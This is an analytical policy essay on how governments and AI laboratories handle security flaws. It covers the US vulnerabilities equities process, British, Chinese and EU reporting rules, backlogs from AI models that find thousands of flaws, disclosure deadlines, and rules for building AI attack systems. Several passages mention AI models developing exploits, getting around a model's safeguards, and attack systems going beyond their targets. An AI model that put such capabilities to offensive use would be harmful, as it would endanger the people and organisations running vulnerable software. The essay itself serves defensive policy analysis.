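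A yearly review made more sense when a secret flaw typically lasted for years. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for zero-days, will shorten its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The deadline is the time a maker has before the team publishes a flaw, so it serves a different purpose from the board's review. Even so, under the 2028 deadline Google would give a maker 30 days to deal with a flaw, while the board could leave the same flaw unexamined for a year.

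### What the published figures leave out

Since 2019, *Title 50* of the U.S. Code has required the Director of National Intelligence to give the congressional intelligence committees classified annual counts of the flaws that agencies submitted for review, excluded from review and disclosed. A public appendix must give the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have patches.

Only one appendix had appeared by early 2025, when Zero Day reported on it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is a single page covering the year to September 2023. The government disclosed 39 flaws that year, 29 of them new submissions and ten from earlier years. The appendix lists the number patched as unknown because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information, so the government cannot show how often its disclosures lead to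 patches.

The board must have decided at least once to keep the ten older flaws. How long it kept them and why it later disclosed them are secret. If it disclosed them because other people had started using them, the reasons would be some of the best available evidence on rediscovery.

Officials have often said that the government discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the other 9% before the NSA could tell them. Reuters reported at the time that the agency often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them, and such flaws still count towards the 91%. A percentage also gives a minor flaw in a rarely used program the same weight as the flaw behind EternalBlue.

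The two published figures are hard to reconcile. If the 29 new disclosures in 2023 were 90% of that year's new submissions, agencies submitted about 32 flaws and kept three. At three a year, the ten old flaws that the board released would have taken more than three years to accumulate. Perhaps the board released several years' worth at once, or kept more in earlier years, or the 90% rate no longer holds. Jason Healey estimated in 2016 that the government was adding fewer than ten flaws a year to its stock and held dozens in total. The 2023 figures are consistent with his estimate, but also with a much larger stock, because they omit every flaw that never reached the board.

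### Flaws and models outside the process

An agency may exclude a flaw from review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government on similar terms. It must report the exclusion to the board's chair, but the other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excluded. According to Zero Day, a seller would want such an agreement so that it could sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that other buyers are especially likely to have, which are among the most dangerous to keep secret.

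An agency can also buy the use of a flaw without learning how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then said it had not bought the technical details and so had nothing to submit for review.

No statute sets out the process, so the president can rewrite the charter. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the default changing from disclosure to secrecy. A 2017 bill, the PATCH Act, would have put the process into law, but Congress did not pass it. The law does require reports about the process, and each intelligence agency must tell Congress within 30 days of any significant change in how it decides which flaws to submit.

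AI creates another gap because the charter covers flaws, not the models that find them. An agency that obtains Mythos, or builds software to run it, has nothing to submit until the model finds a flaw.

Even then, it isn't clear when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. A model may produce thousands of reports that nobody has checked, or find a flaw in the middle of an operation, use it and move on. An agency that wanted to avoid the board could leave the reports unread. The charter also excludes poorly configured systems, so it would not cover the weak passwords that Claude used to get into real companies' systems during its tests.

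A bill in the U.S. Congress, the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2027, would give the NSA's director 90 days to judge whether the government's process for keeping or disclosing flaws can handle those in AI systems themselves, such as ways to steal a model or get around its safeguards. If it could not, and the public interest justified a review, the director would have another 30 days to set one up. The director would also have to brief Congress on how many flaws AI is finding and whether faster discovery by outsiders "materially alters the equity of disclosure".

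The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommended in August that the Senate pass the bill. The bill would leave the assessment to the agency that runs the secretariat and has the most to lose from stricter rules, though the director would have to consult the CIA and FBI. It would not bring models that find flaws under review. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge in AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

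### The case for keeping fewer flaws

Bruce Schneier has argued for more than a decade that the NSA should disclose far more of the flaws it finds, because American companies and hospitals run the same software as its targets. This argument doesn't depend on other people often finding the same flaws, since a single leak on the scale of EternalBlue could do more harm than many successful operations do good.

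Comments by Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, suggest that the board underestimates the harm. She told Zero Day that nobody has a reliable formula for estimating it, and that even Microsoft finds it hard to judge the risk from its own flaws. A maker may know how many direct customers it has, but other companies build its code into medical devices, cash machines and industrial equipment without telling it. The board probably can't count those machines if the maker can't.

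Richard Ledgett, the NSA's deputy director until 2017, answered the critics in Lawfare in August 2017, a few weeks after NotPetya. He noted that Microsoft had already patched the flaws that WannaCry and NotPetya exploited, and he placed much of the responsibility on those who had not updated their computers. His argument is fair for the last weeks before the attacks, when a patch was available, but it does not apply to the five years in which the NSA kept the flaw secret.

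His argument about other governments is harder to answer: Russia and China would keep the flaws they found secret whatever the United States did, so a country that disclosed everything would lose intelligence and still face attacks. Joyce made a similar case when he released the charter, writing that some flaws were needed against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked," according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017).

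In January 2016, while he still ran the NSA's hacking unit, Joyce told a conference that zero-days were less important than people assumed. Patient attackers, he said, could usually get in through stolen passwords or known but unpatched flaws, which was easier and less risky. If so, the NSA could disclose most of the flaws it holds in common software and still enter most networks. But the networks it could not enter would probably belong to well-defended targets, such as a weapons programme or another country's spies, where the intelligence may be most valuable.

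In 2016, Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, the NSA's British equivalent, made a more technical argument that disclosure can expose past operations as well as future ones. Once a flaw is public, a target that keeps recordings of its network traffic can search them for signs that the flaw was used, work out what the agency took, and perhaps recognise other tools that arrived with the attack. Reporting the flaw to the maker anonymously hides who found it but doesn't prevent this search.

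Keeping the flaw only postpones the problem Aitel and Tait raise. Someone will eventually find or fix it, and the target can search its recordings then. Postponement still helps while an operation is running or an agent is in danger, which is a reason to delay disclosure for months but seldom for five years.

The public evidence probably makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because the damage from EternalBlue was visible while the intelligence it produced remains secret. Former NSA employees told the Washington Post that the exploit had yielded extraordinary intelligence, but outsiders cannot check this. The two sides also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Ledgett objected to disclosing every flaw, but the charter he supported already favours disclosure in most cases. A review group that Obama appointed in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, recommended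 that agencies keep zero-days only rarely, and briefly, for high-priority intelligence.

The case for disclosure is strongest for programs like Gridleaf, which nearly everyone uses, and weakest for specialised equipment that nobody in the government's own country uses. The board would probably reach the same answer if it applied the charter's criteria honestly. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, because its members' votes are not public. An aide to Senator Wyden told Zero Day that even the number of cases in which offensive agencies outvote defensive ones is secret.

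### Britain's equities process

GCHQ published an outline of its own process in November 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies considers each flaw, starting from the assumption that they will disclose it. The panel includes the NCSC, which defends British networks but is part of GCHQ. If the experts cannot agree, the case goes to a board with members from other departments and a chair who usually comes from the NCSC. A committee under the NCSC's chief executive deals with the hardest cases. Officials review each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

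Britain gives its defensive agency more formal influence than the United States does, since the NSA runs the American secretariat. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who checks how the British agencies use their surveillance powers, also examines the equities process, and the American process has no comparable outside oversight. But GCHQ doesn't publish how many flaws it keeps, and the British public can't judge the results any more easily than the American public can.

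British officials can skip the review for a flaw that an ally has already considered and shared. American agencies can also exclude flaws received from foreign governments from theirs. The country that found a shared flaw may therefore be the only one to review it, and its officials have no particular reason to weigh the risk to the other country's hospitals.

### China's 48-hour rule

Since September 2021, companies that make network products in China, whether software or hardware, have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers need official agreement to publish details before a patch is ready, and may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

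The government soon showed that it expected early notice. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging program that a huge number of websites used, and reported it to the American foundation that maintained the program. Because the company had not told the authorities quickly enough, the ministry suspended a partnership with it for six months.

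There is good evidence that the reports reach China's security services. In a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the industry ministry shares the reports with the national emergency response centre. They also found that the centre's partners include companies that work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a unit of the ministry itself. The Ministry of State Security also runs one of China's public flaw databases. In 2017 the American company Recorded Future found that this database was slow to publish flaws useful to hackers. A few months later, the company reported that someone had changed the publication dates to hide the delays.

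Evidence that the services use the reports in attacks is less direct. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state groups had used more zero-days in the year after the rule took effect, and that the rule was a likely reason. But the groups might have improved without it. In an earlier and clearer case, a researcher won a hacking contest in China in November 2018 with an iPhone exploit, and hackers used almost the same exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. That was nearly three years before the reporting rule, so it shows that the state used researchers' discoveries but not that it uses companies' reports.

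The rule also makes disclosure elsewhere riskier. Suppose Gridleaf's maker has a Chinese subsidiary that must comply. If the NSA tells the company about the flaw on 6 April, the subsidiary may have to report it by 8 April, weeks before a patch is ready. Chinese hackers could then use the flaw against American offices. Defenders of retention did not have this argument in 2017, but it is limited, because a report to the company from any other finder would trigger the same deadline. A better response than retention would be for the maker to prepare the patch with a small team outside China, if Chinese law and its corporate structure allow it.

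The United States is building its own channel for reporting flaws. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* describes a clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June 2026, in which agencies and AI companies will find flaws and coordinate repairs. It differs from the Chinese rule in important ways, because companies can decline to take part and the stated purpose is to fix flaws. But its members include the director of the NSA, an agency that could use the reported flaws itself.

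### The European Union's 24-hour rule

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the European Union to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting. *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026) quotes the Act's test as "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A maker that finds a flaw itself but sees no sign of an attack doesn't have to report it under this rule.

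| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws to report | Any in the company's products | Those that attackers are exploiting |
| First report due | Within 48 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives it | The industry ministry | National response teams and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency |

According to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the company then sends general information and a first assessment within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available. A single online platform carries each report to the company's national response team, to those of other member states where the product is available, and to ENISA. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported that the platform was live by mid-September.

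The duty falls on companies, so a European intelligence agency that finds a flaw can keep it. But the rule could still shorten the time that any government can use a flaw. If a ministry in Paris caught the NSA's Gridleaf exploit and told the product's maker, the company would have 24 hours to warn the authorities. It is less clear whether a member state's own police or spies could count as a "malicious actor", and a company might reasonably prefer to report the flaw and leave that question to lawyers.

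The drawback is that the reports gather descriptions of unpatched flaws in one place. In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a real-time database of such flaws. They feared that some agencies would use it for spying and that hackers would try to steal it. They asked the EU to forbid agencies from using the reports for intelligence or attacks. The signatories included Moussouris and Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency.

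The final law reduces the danger in some ways. The response team that first receives a report can delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, and the early reports need only general information, so a thief would find far less in them than in the NSA's stock of working exploits. At least one attacker also already has each reported flaw. But a thief could learn where to search from a report that names a product and the kind of mistake in it, and AI has made searching much easier. Xiao and colleagues' models needed a patch to build their Firefox exploits, so nobody has yet shown how far a model could get with only a short official description.

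## Handling flaws that AI finds by the thousand

The American review board took more than three weeks to decide on one flaw in Gridleaf. If it met for eight hours a month and spent ten minutes on each flaw, it could review 576 a year. Organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model reported more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. At that rate, the board would need more than 17 years to review them all.

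Those organisations wanted their flaws fixed, so the board never had to review them. But an agency using the same model could find as many, and the charter would require it to submit most of the ones unknown to the products' makers. So many flaws also cause trouble for people who do not want to keep any of them secret.

### From 23,019 candidates to 421 patches

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 instead of releasing it, so that defenders could find and fix flaws before other developers had an equally good model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for running the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Participants could use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software got a small share of the money.

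Anthropic also searched open-source code itself. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* that by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Someone still had to check that each flaw was real and that an attacker could reach it. Outside security firms assessed 1,752 of the findings, judged 90.6% of them valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. If that second rate held for all 6,202, about 3,900 would be high or critical.

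Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the well-known data-transfer program curl, accepted only one of five flaws that Mythos had identified in it, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). Five reports are too few to contradict the firms' results, and Stenberg applied a stricter test. He asked whether each flaw deserved a CVE record, the standard public entry for a known vulnerability. But maintainers have to check every report they receive, including the bad ones.

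Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has reported to maintainers. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from *Policy Pulse*.

| | 22 May 2026 | About 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 2,300 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 392 |
| Known patches | 97 | 421 |
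| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 1,879 |

Over those 15 weeks, Anthropic sent about 48 reports a week and learned of about 22 patches a week, so the number waiting grew by 380. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than a year and a half to clear the 1,879, even if Anthropic sent nothing new. The real number of patches is probably higher, since Anthropic counts only those it knows about.

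About five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, compared 26,153 findings with Anthropic's disclosure ledger. The ledger contained 2,736 of them. Anthropic had marked 202 of those as fixed and withdrawn 245, and another 191 had apparently not reached a maintainer yet. The dashboard shows 421 patches, possibly because the ledger lags behind it, but that is still only 1.6% of the findings.

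In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number of patches in May "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it. Most of the reports were probably only weeks old at the time, which partly explains the shortfall, but by September their age explained less of it. The details he wanted are hard to publish because they would describe flaws that attackers could still use.

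Commercial software makers have moved faster. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. In July Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update.

Hurried patching may also have caused outages. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the NSA and the agency that runs American air traffic control, all within one week in November. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

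Public record-keeping is also behind. In September, FIRST, an association of security response teams, expected about 66,000 flaws to be published as CVE records in all of 2026. The count passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The US government's vulnerability database had already set aside 29,000 backlogged entries in May, *Policy Pulse* reported. A hospital that relies on such a database to decide what to patch first therefore gets less help as the number of flaws grows.

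### Why a queue of open flaws is a stockpile

An agency's stockpile and a laboratory's queue both consist of notes on unpatched flaws in other people's computers. The laboratory does not intend to attack anyone, but a thief who copies its notes can use them to do so.

Unlike an agency that keeps flaws to use them, a laboratory that wants every flaw fixed gains nothing from keeping one, so each month of delay only adds risk. The flaws still go unfixed because nobody has had time to check or repair them.

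In 2016, Healey estimated that the NSA held only dozens of flaws. He had expected hundreds, as had most of the hackers in his audience, according to Fortune's *When Government Secrets Keep You Safe* (2016). Anthropic's 1,879 reports without a known patch are many times Healey's estimate. These flaws are less dangerous on average, because an agency keeps the flaws that work best in attacks, while Anthropic's queue includes minor mistakes in obscure programs. But if p is 13.5%, the better of the older estimates, other people would find about 250 of the 1,879 within a year. AI has probably raised p above that for popular open-source code.

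Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, doubts that keeping vulnerability reports confidential still achieves much. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that attackers can ask their own models to find the same flaws. Working out which of a model's findings are real is now the hard part, and attackers probably struggle with it too.

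If so, a checked list is worth much more to a thief than a raw one. Someone who stole all 23,019 candidates would have weeks of sorting to do, whereas the security firms' results would show which flaws were real and serious. The laboratory, the firm that did the checking and the maintainer may each hold a copy of such results, and a thief needs to break into only one of them.

So far there is little public evidence of criminals finding zero-days this way. In testimony that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in June, Google said it had confirmed one case of attackers using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which they planned to use in the mass attack that Google helped to stop. Google inferred that states were also using AI to develop such exploits.

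### Restricting the model and pacing the reports

A laboratory can slow attackers down by limiting who can use its model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. OpenAI took a similar step in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest functions at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

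The restriction helps only if people use the time to fix flaws. By August, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched much of what Mythos Preview could do. Around 1 September, Anthropic's dashboard showed patches for 18% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Makers who update their products automatically probably did much better, but many open-source projects lost their head start before making most of the repairs.

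The laboratory also decides how fast to send reports. Suppose a model finds 100 real flaws in a project whose two volunteers can together fix five a week. If the laboratory sends all 100 at once, the volunteers can choose the worst to fix first, but their mailbox then contains a list of 95 flaws they cannot fix that week. If it sends five a week in order of severity, the mailbox stays nearly empty, but the laboratory holds the list and has to judge severity without knowing how people use the program. Either way, the last repair comes in week 20 unless the project gets more people or ready-made patches.

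### Three disclosure policies

A deadline for publication discourages software makers from ignoring reports. OpenAI published its policy for flaws it finds in other people's software in June 2025, and Anthropic published one for flaws that Claude finds in March 2026. Google's best-known policy is Project Zero's.

| | Deadline for a patch | Technical details after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw | Usually about 45 days later |
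| Google Project Zero | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw | 30 days later |
| OpenAI | No fixed deadline | No fixed date |

Anthropic also promises that a person will check each report before sending it, and that it will agree on a pace with maintainers who face many reports at once. OpenAI first reports flaws privately and reserves the right to publish them if the public interest requires it. OpenAI's approach suits overloaded volunteers, but it puts less pressure on slow companies, and outsiders cannot tell when OpenAI has waited too long.

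Fixed deadlines work badly with a large backlog. By 20 August, 90 days had passed since Anthropic reported the last of the 1,596 flaws on its May dashboard. Even if all the patches known by September and all the reports VulnCheck counted as withdrawn were for flaws in that group, about 930 flaws would have been past the 90-day deadline without a known patch. Publishing them all would have given attackers a long list of flaws to exploit, but extending the deadline for hundreds of them would have shown maintainers that they could miss it without consequences.

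Google is nevertheless shortening its deadline, to 30 days by 2028. This makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws themselves, because keeping the flaws secret for longer then protects nobody. CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*, a podcast episode with the security researcher Gal Elbaz, says the 90-day norm dates from a time when people found and reported the flaws. The organisation that runs the CVE list and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, have both said they cannot keep up with the reports. Volunteers who maintain software can't respond to a shorter deadline by hiring more engineers, as a large company might.

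### Hashes as proof of what a laboratory knew

A laboratory can publicly record that it has found a flaw while keeping the flaw confidential. It writes a report and runs it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the report changes the string completely, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the report. The laboratory publishes the string immediately and the report after the flaw is patched. Anyone can then hash the report and check that the result matches the published string.

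Anthropic published hashes like this when it announced Mythos Preview, because most of the flaws it wanted to describe had no patches. Google's Project Zero instead names the product and its maker, but not the flaw itself, within about a week of reporting a flaw. Users then know that a patch should be coming, but attackers also get a hint about where to look.

A matching hash shows only that the laboratory had the report by a certain date, not that it told the maker promptly or told nobody else. A laboratory could also avoid hashing findings it handled badly, so an auditor would need the full list of findings.

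### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and security, in early June 2026. According to *Policy Pulse*, the order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for security flaws found with AI. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA.

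Companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government bodies can submit flaws to Gold Eagle. The organisers also planned to search for flaws with closed models such as Mythos. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the intake system. Engineers from industry and government check the submissions, decide which matter most and work on repairs. A second system, VINTS, is meant to share the results with the people who need them. This description comes from The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, which also reported that Gold Eagle was already accepting flaws while officials were still working out how to distribute the information without leaks.

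The White House promised that Gold Eagle would give defenders "prioritized and actionable threat and remediation information" (quoted in Inside Privacy). It is also supposed to keep organisations from duplicating each other's scans of the same code. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) presents Gold Eagle to companies as one of several new options for sharing flaws that AI models find.

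In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026), experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. *Policy Pulse*, whose publisher promotes standard rules for reporting flaws, criticised the order for leaving the flood of AI reports to channels designed for human researchers. It also warned that a federal clearinghouse might quietly compete with existing ways of reporting flaws.

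The Glasswing figures strengthen the first complaint. Avoiding duplicate scans saves effort in finding flaws, which was already the fast part. The engineers who repair software could help more, but officials did not say at the launch how many there would be.

Others want governments to do more. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) relays the summary of an article that calls for a coordinated national and international effort involving software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency responders. The article pays particular attention to old, unsupported systems, which faster reporting will not fix.

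### Whether an agency may keep a submitted flaw

The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, supports the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, so a company might reasonably ask whether the NSA could use a submitted flaw in its own attacks. Officials described Gold Eagle as a way to repair software, but in the launch statements reported by The Record, they did not promise that agencies would never keep a submitted flaw for themselves.

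The closest thing to a public rule is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law that Gold Eagle relies on. Federal agencies may use information that companies share under the act only for listed purposes, chiefly protecting computer systems from threats and vulnerabilities. It would be hard to justify reading a foreign ministry's email on that ground. But the list also includes preventing serious economic harm, and an agency might argue that breaking into a hostile hacking group's computers protects American ones.

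The act sets no deadline for an agency to tell a product's maker about a flaw, so slow handling alone would not violate it. It was also due to expire in September 2026, and a senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the act.

The VEP offers limited extra protection because the board may still vote to keep a flaw, so no public rule clearly requires the government to disclose every flaw that companies submit. The risk is smallest when a company reports a flaw in its own product, because it can publish a patch whatever the government does. The risk is greater when someone reports a flaw in another company's product and relies on the government to warn that company.

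### Healey and Daniel's case for moving beyond the VEP

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel argue that AI will find so many flaws that the government needs to change how it decides which ones to keep for its operations. Daniel oversaw the VEP under President Obama, and Healey has studied it for a decade. They recall that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers.

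Suppose an agency's models find 2,000 eligible flaws a year, or 40 a week. Under the charter, other agencies have five business days to work out how each product is used and whether to object. If the board keeps only 5% of the flaws, it adds 100 a year to its stock of undisclosed flaws. It also reviews past decisions to keep flaws every year, so by the fifth year it could have up to 400 of them to reconsider. Officials would either fall behind or approve recommendations they had hardly read.

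A government could instead decide by category. It might send every flaw in widely used software straight to the maker unless an agency specifically asks to keep it, and have the board consider only those requests. Requests should be much rarer than finds, because an operation against one target needs only a few good exploits.

That possibility also gives critics an argument against replacing the VEP. The board already settles uncontested cases without a vote, so a short amendment letting agencies disclose flaws without prior review might remove most of the workload. Replacing the VEP would also be politically risky, because a president who rewrites the charter could drop its preference for disclosure.

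Rules for whole categories of flaws can also miss exceptions. A rule that lets agencies keep flaws in specialised industrial equipment might work well until one of those flaws affects a controller used in hundreds of water plants. Case-by-case review could catch such a flaw because somebody has to check where each product is used, which is partly why it is slow.

The most serious problem is that there are too few people to fix the flaws that get disclosed. Maintainers already have 1,879 reports from Anthropic of flaws with no known patch. If the government sent them 2,000 more, it would hold fewer undisclosed flaws, but most of those flaws would stay open. Faster decisions in Washington would protect few people unless the government also paid for patches. Healey and Daniel are right that the VEP can't handle these numbers, but replacing it would not end the shortage.

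### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Replacing the mathematics that many programs share is harder than fixing a flaw in one program. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results from Mythos Preview. The model weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and improved an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish both.

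The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained that anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. A small improvement like the AES result is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

In December the findings did concern systems in use, and the public got far less information. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, give the order of events:

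| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which outside cryptographers call impractical |
| 2 December | The NSA calls for a faster change to that newer encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies about systems in current use |
| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and a White House office say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
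| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries behind the NSA's warning |

Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that the events of 30 November and 2 December were two separate discoveries. Many readers took them for one. The first is public and concerns the newer "post-quantum" cryptographic methods. The second, which is secret, concerns some of the older methods that protect the internet today.

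In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and said they were strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop such attacks.

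*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been "briefed on something" and couldn't give all the details. Prince advised people to assume that the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two families of methods that let computers exchange keys and sign data. British officials confirmed that the discovery existed and saw no immediate threat.

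The official messages were confusing. In its notice, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat", but its joint statement with other agencies sounded calmer. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They could both be true, because a weakness may be serious for a document that must stay secret for 20 years without letting anyone empty a bank account this week. But people could not judge this without knowing which algorithm was weak, or how weak. The price of bitcoin, whose signatures rely on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

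### Why an algorithm has no patch

When the NSA tells Gridleaf's maker about a flaw, that company can repair the program and send out an update. No single company can do the same for an algorithm that thousands of products from different makers use. In this case the weakness is in the mathematics, so correcting the code would not help. Each maker has to add a replacement algorithm, and two computers can use it only when both have it. A bank that updates its servers in January may have to keep accepting the old method until its customers' phones and its suppliers' machines have changed too.

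A new algorithm also can't protect messages that someone has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can. Each month of delay in switching algorithms adds to what they may eventually read, even if nobody can use the weakness today.

A 90-day deadline makes little sense here, because there are too many affected makers to warn in confidence and most could not meet it. Keeping the weakness secret is also risky, because another team could find it without access to a target, using only a good enough model and the public algorithm. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories had already made such discoveries separately, which is good evidence that a third could.

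The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The companies consult the NSA, which could gain more from such knowledge than almost anyone. Under the VEP charter, the NSA also takes responsibility for flaws in cryptographic functions it has approved and submits them for review itself. No public document shows whether the VEP's review board considered these findings.

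The NSA publicly warned foreign targets as well as Americans to change their encryption, which suggests that it chose defence in this case. But an agency could do that and still read traffic it had already recorded. The laboratories could have published hashes of their results to let them prove later what they knew and when, but their statement doesn't mention any.

Keeping the method secret is easier to defend than keeping the algorithm's name secret, because attackers could use a working method immediately. If the name were public, makers would know which products to change first, but rival laboratories would also know where to point their models. The companies have not said which consideration decided the matter.

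The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026) in July, noted that the world was already moving from RSA and elliptic curves to post-quantum algorithms. Replacements therefore exist, and according to the December statement, the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic's attack of 30 November shows that later research may weaken the replacements too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that an organisation's readiness depends on being able to swap algorithms quickly, whichever one it uses now.

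Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the statement. They have skilled staff and know exactly what is wrong. A hospital has neither advantage, and some of its equipment may have the old algorithm built into a chip that no update can change.

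## Rules for building and holding AI attack systems

Patching a flaw or replacing a weak algorithm doesn't change the model that found the weakness. An agency that discloses every flaw can still lose the model or use it against the wrong network. Rules for the attack system itself could cover whether to build it, how to store it, what it may attack, and what its owner must do after losing control of it.

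### Review before building

Before an agency trained a model for attacks, or connected an existing model to attack tools, people outside the unit responsible would estimate the harm the system could do if someone stole it or it went beyond its target. They could then approve the project, set conditions on it or refuse it.

Armed forces already review new weapons, but mostly for reasons other than the risk of theft. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A tool can pass that test and still do great harm if stolen. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but its 2023 version excludes autonomous systems for operations in cyberspace. Cyber Command's "blowback assessment"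 comes before a mission, when the tool already exists. The idea that developers should consider theft before building a tool is an inference from EternalBlue and the CIA leak.

*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025) proposed that Congress let a government body test AI laboratories' most advanced models for cyber risks, or compel such tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed a weaker rule, under which developers would report their own test results. That proposal relied on an executive order that has since been revoked.

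A legislature's intelligence committees could enforce reviews at agencies by refusing to fund projects that skipped them. This would delay projects and sometimes end them. Deciding when a review should start is harder, because a general-purpose model can become good at hacking without anyone planning it. One workable rule would be to start a review when someone switches off a model's cyber safeguards or gives it attack tools.

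### Storing tools and reporting their loss

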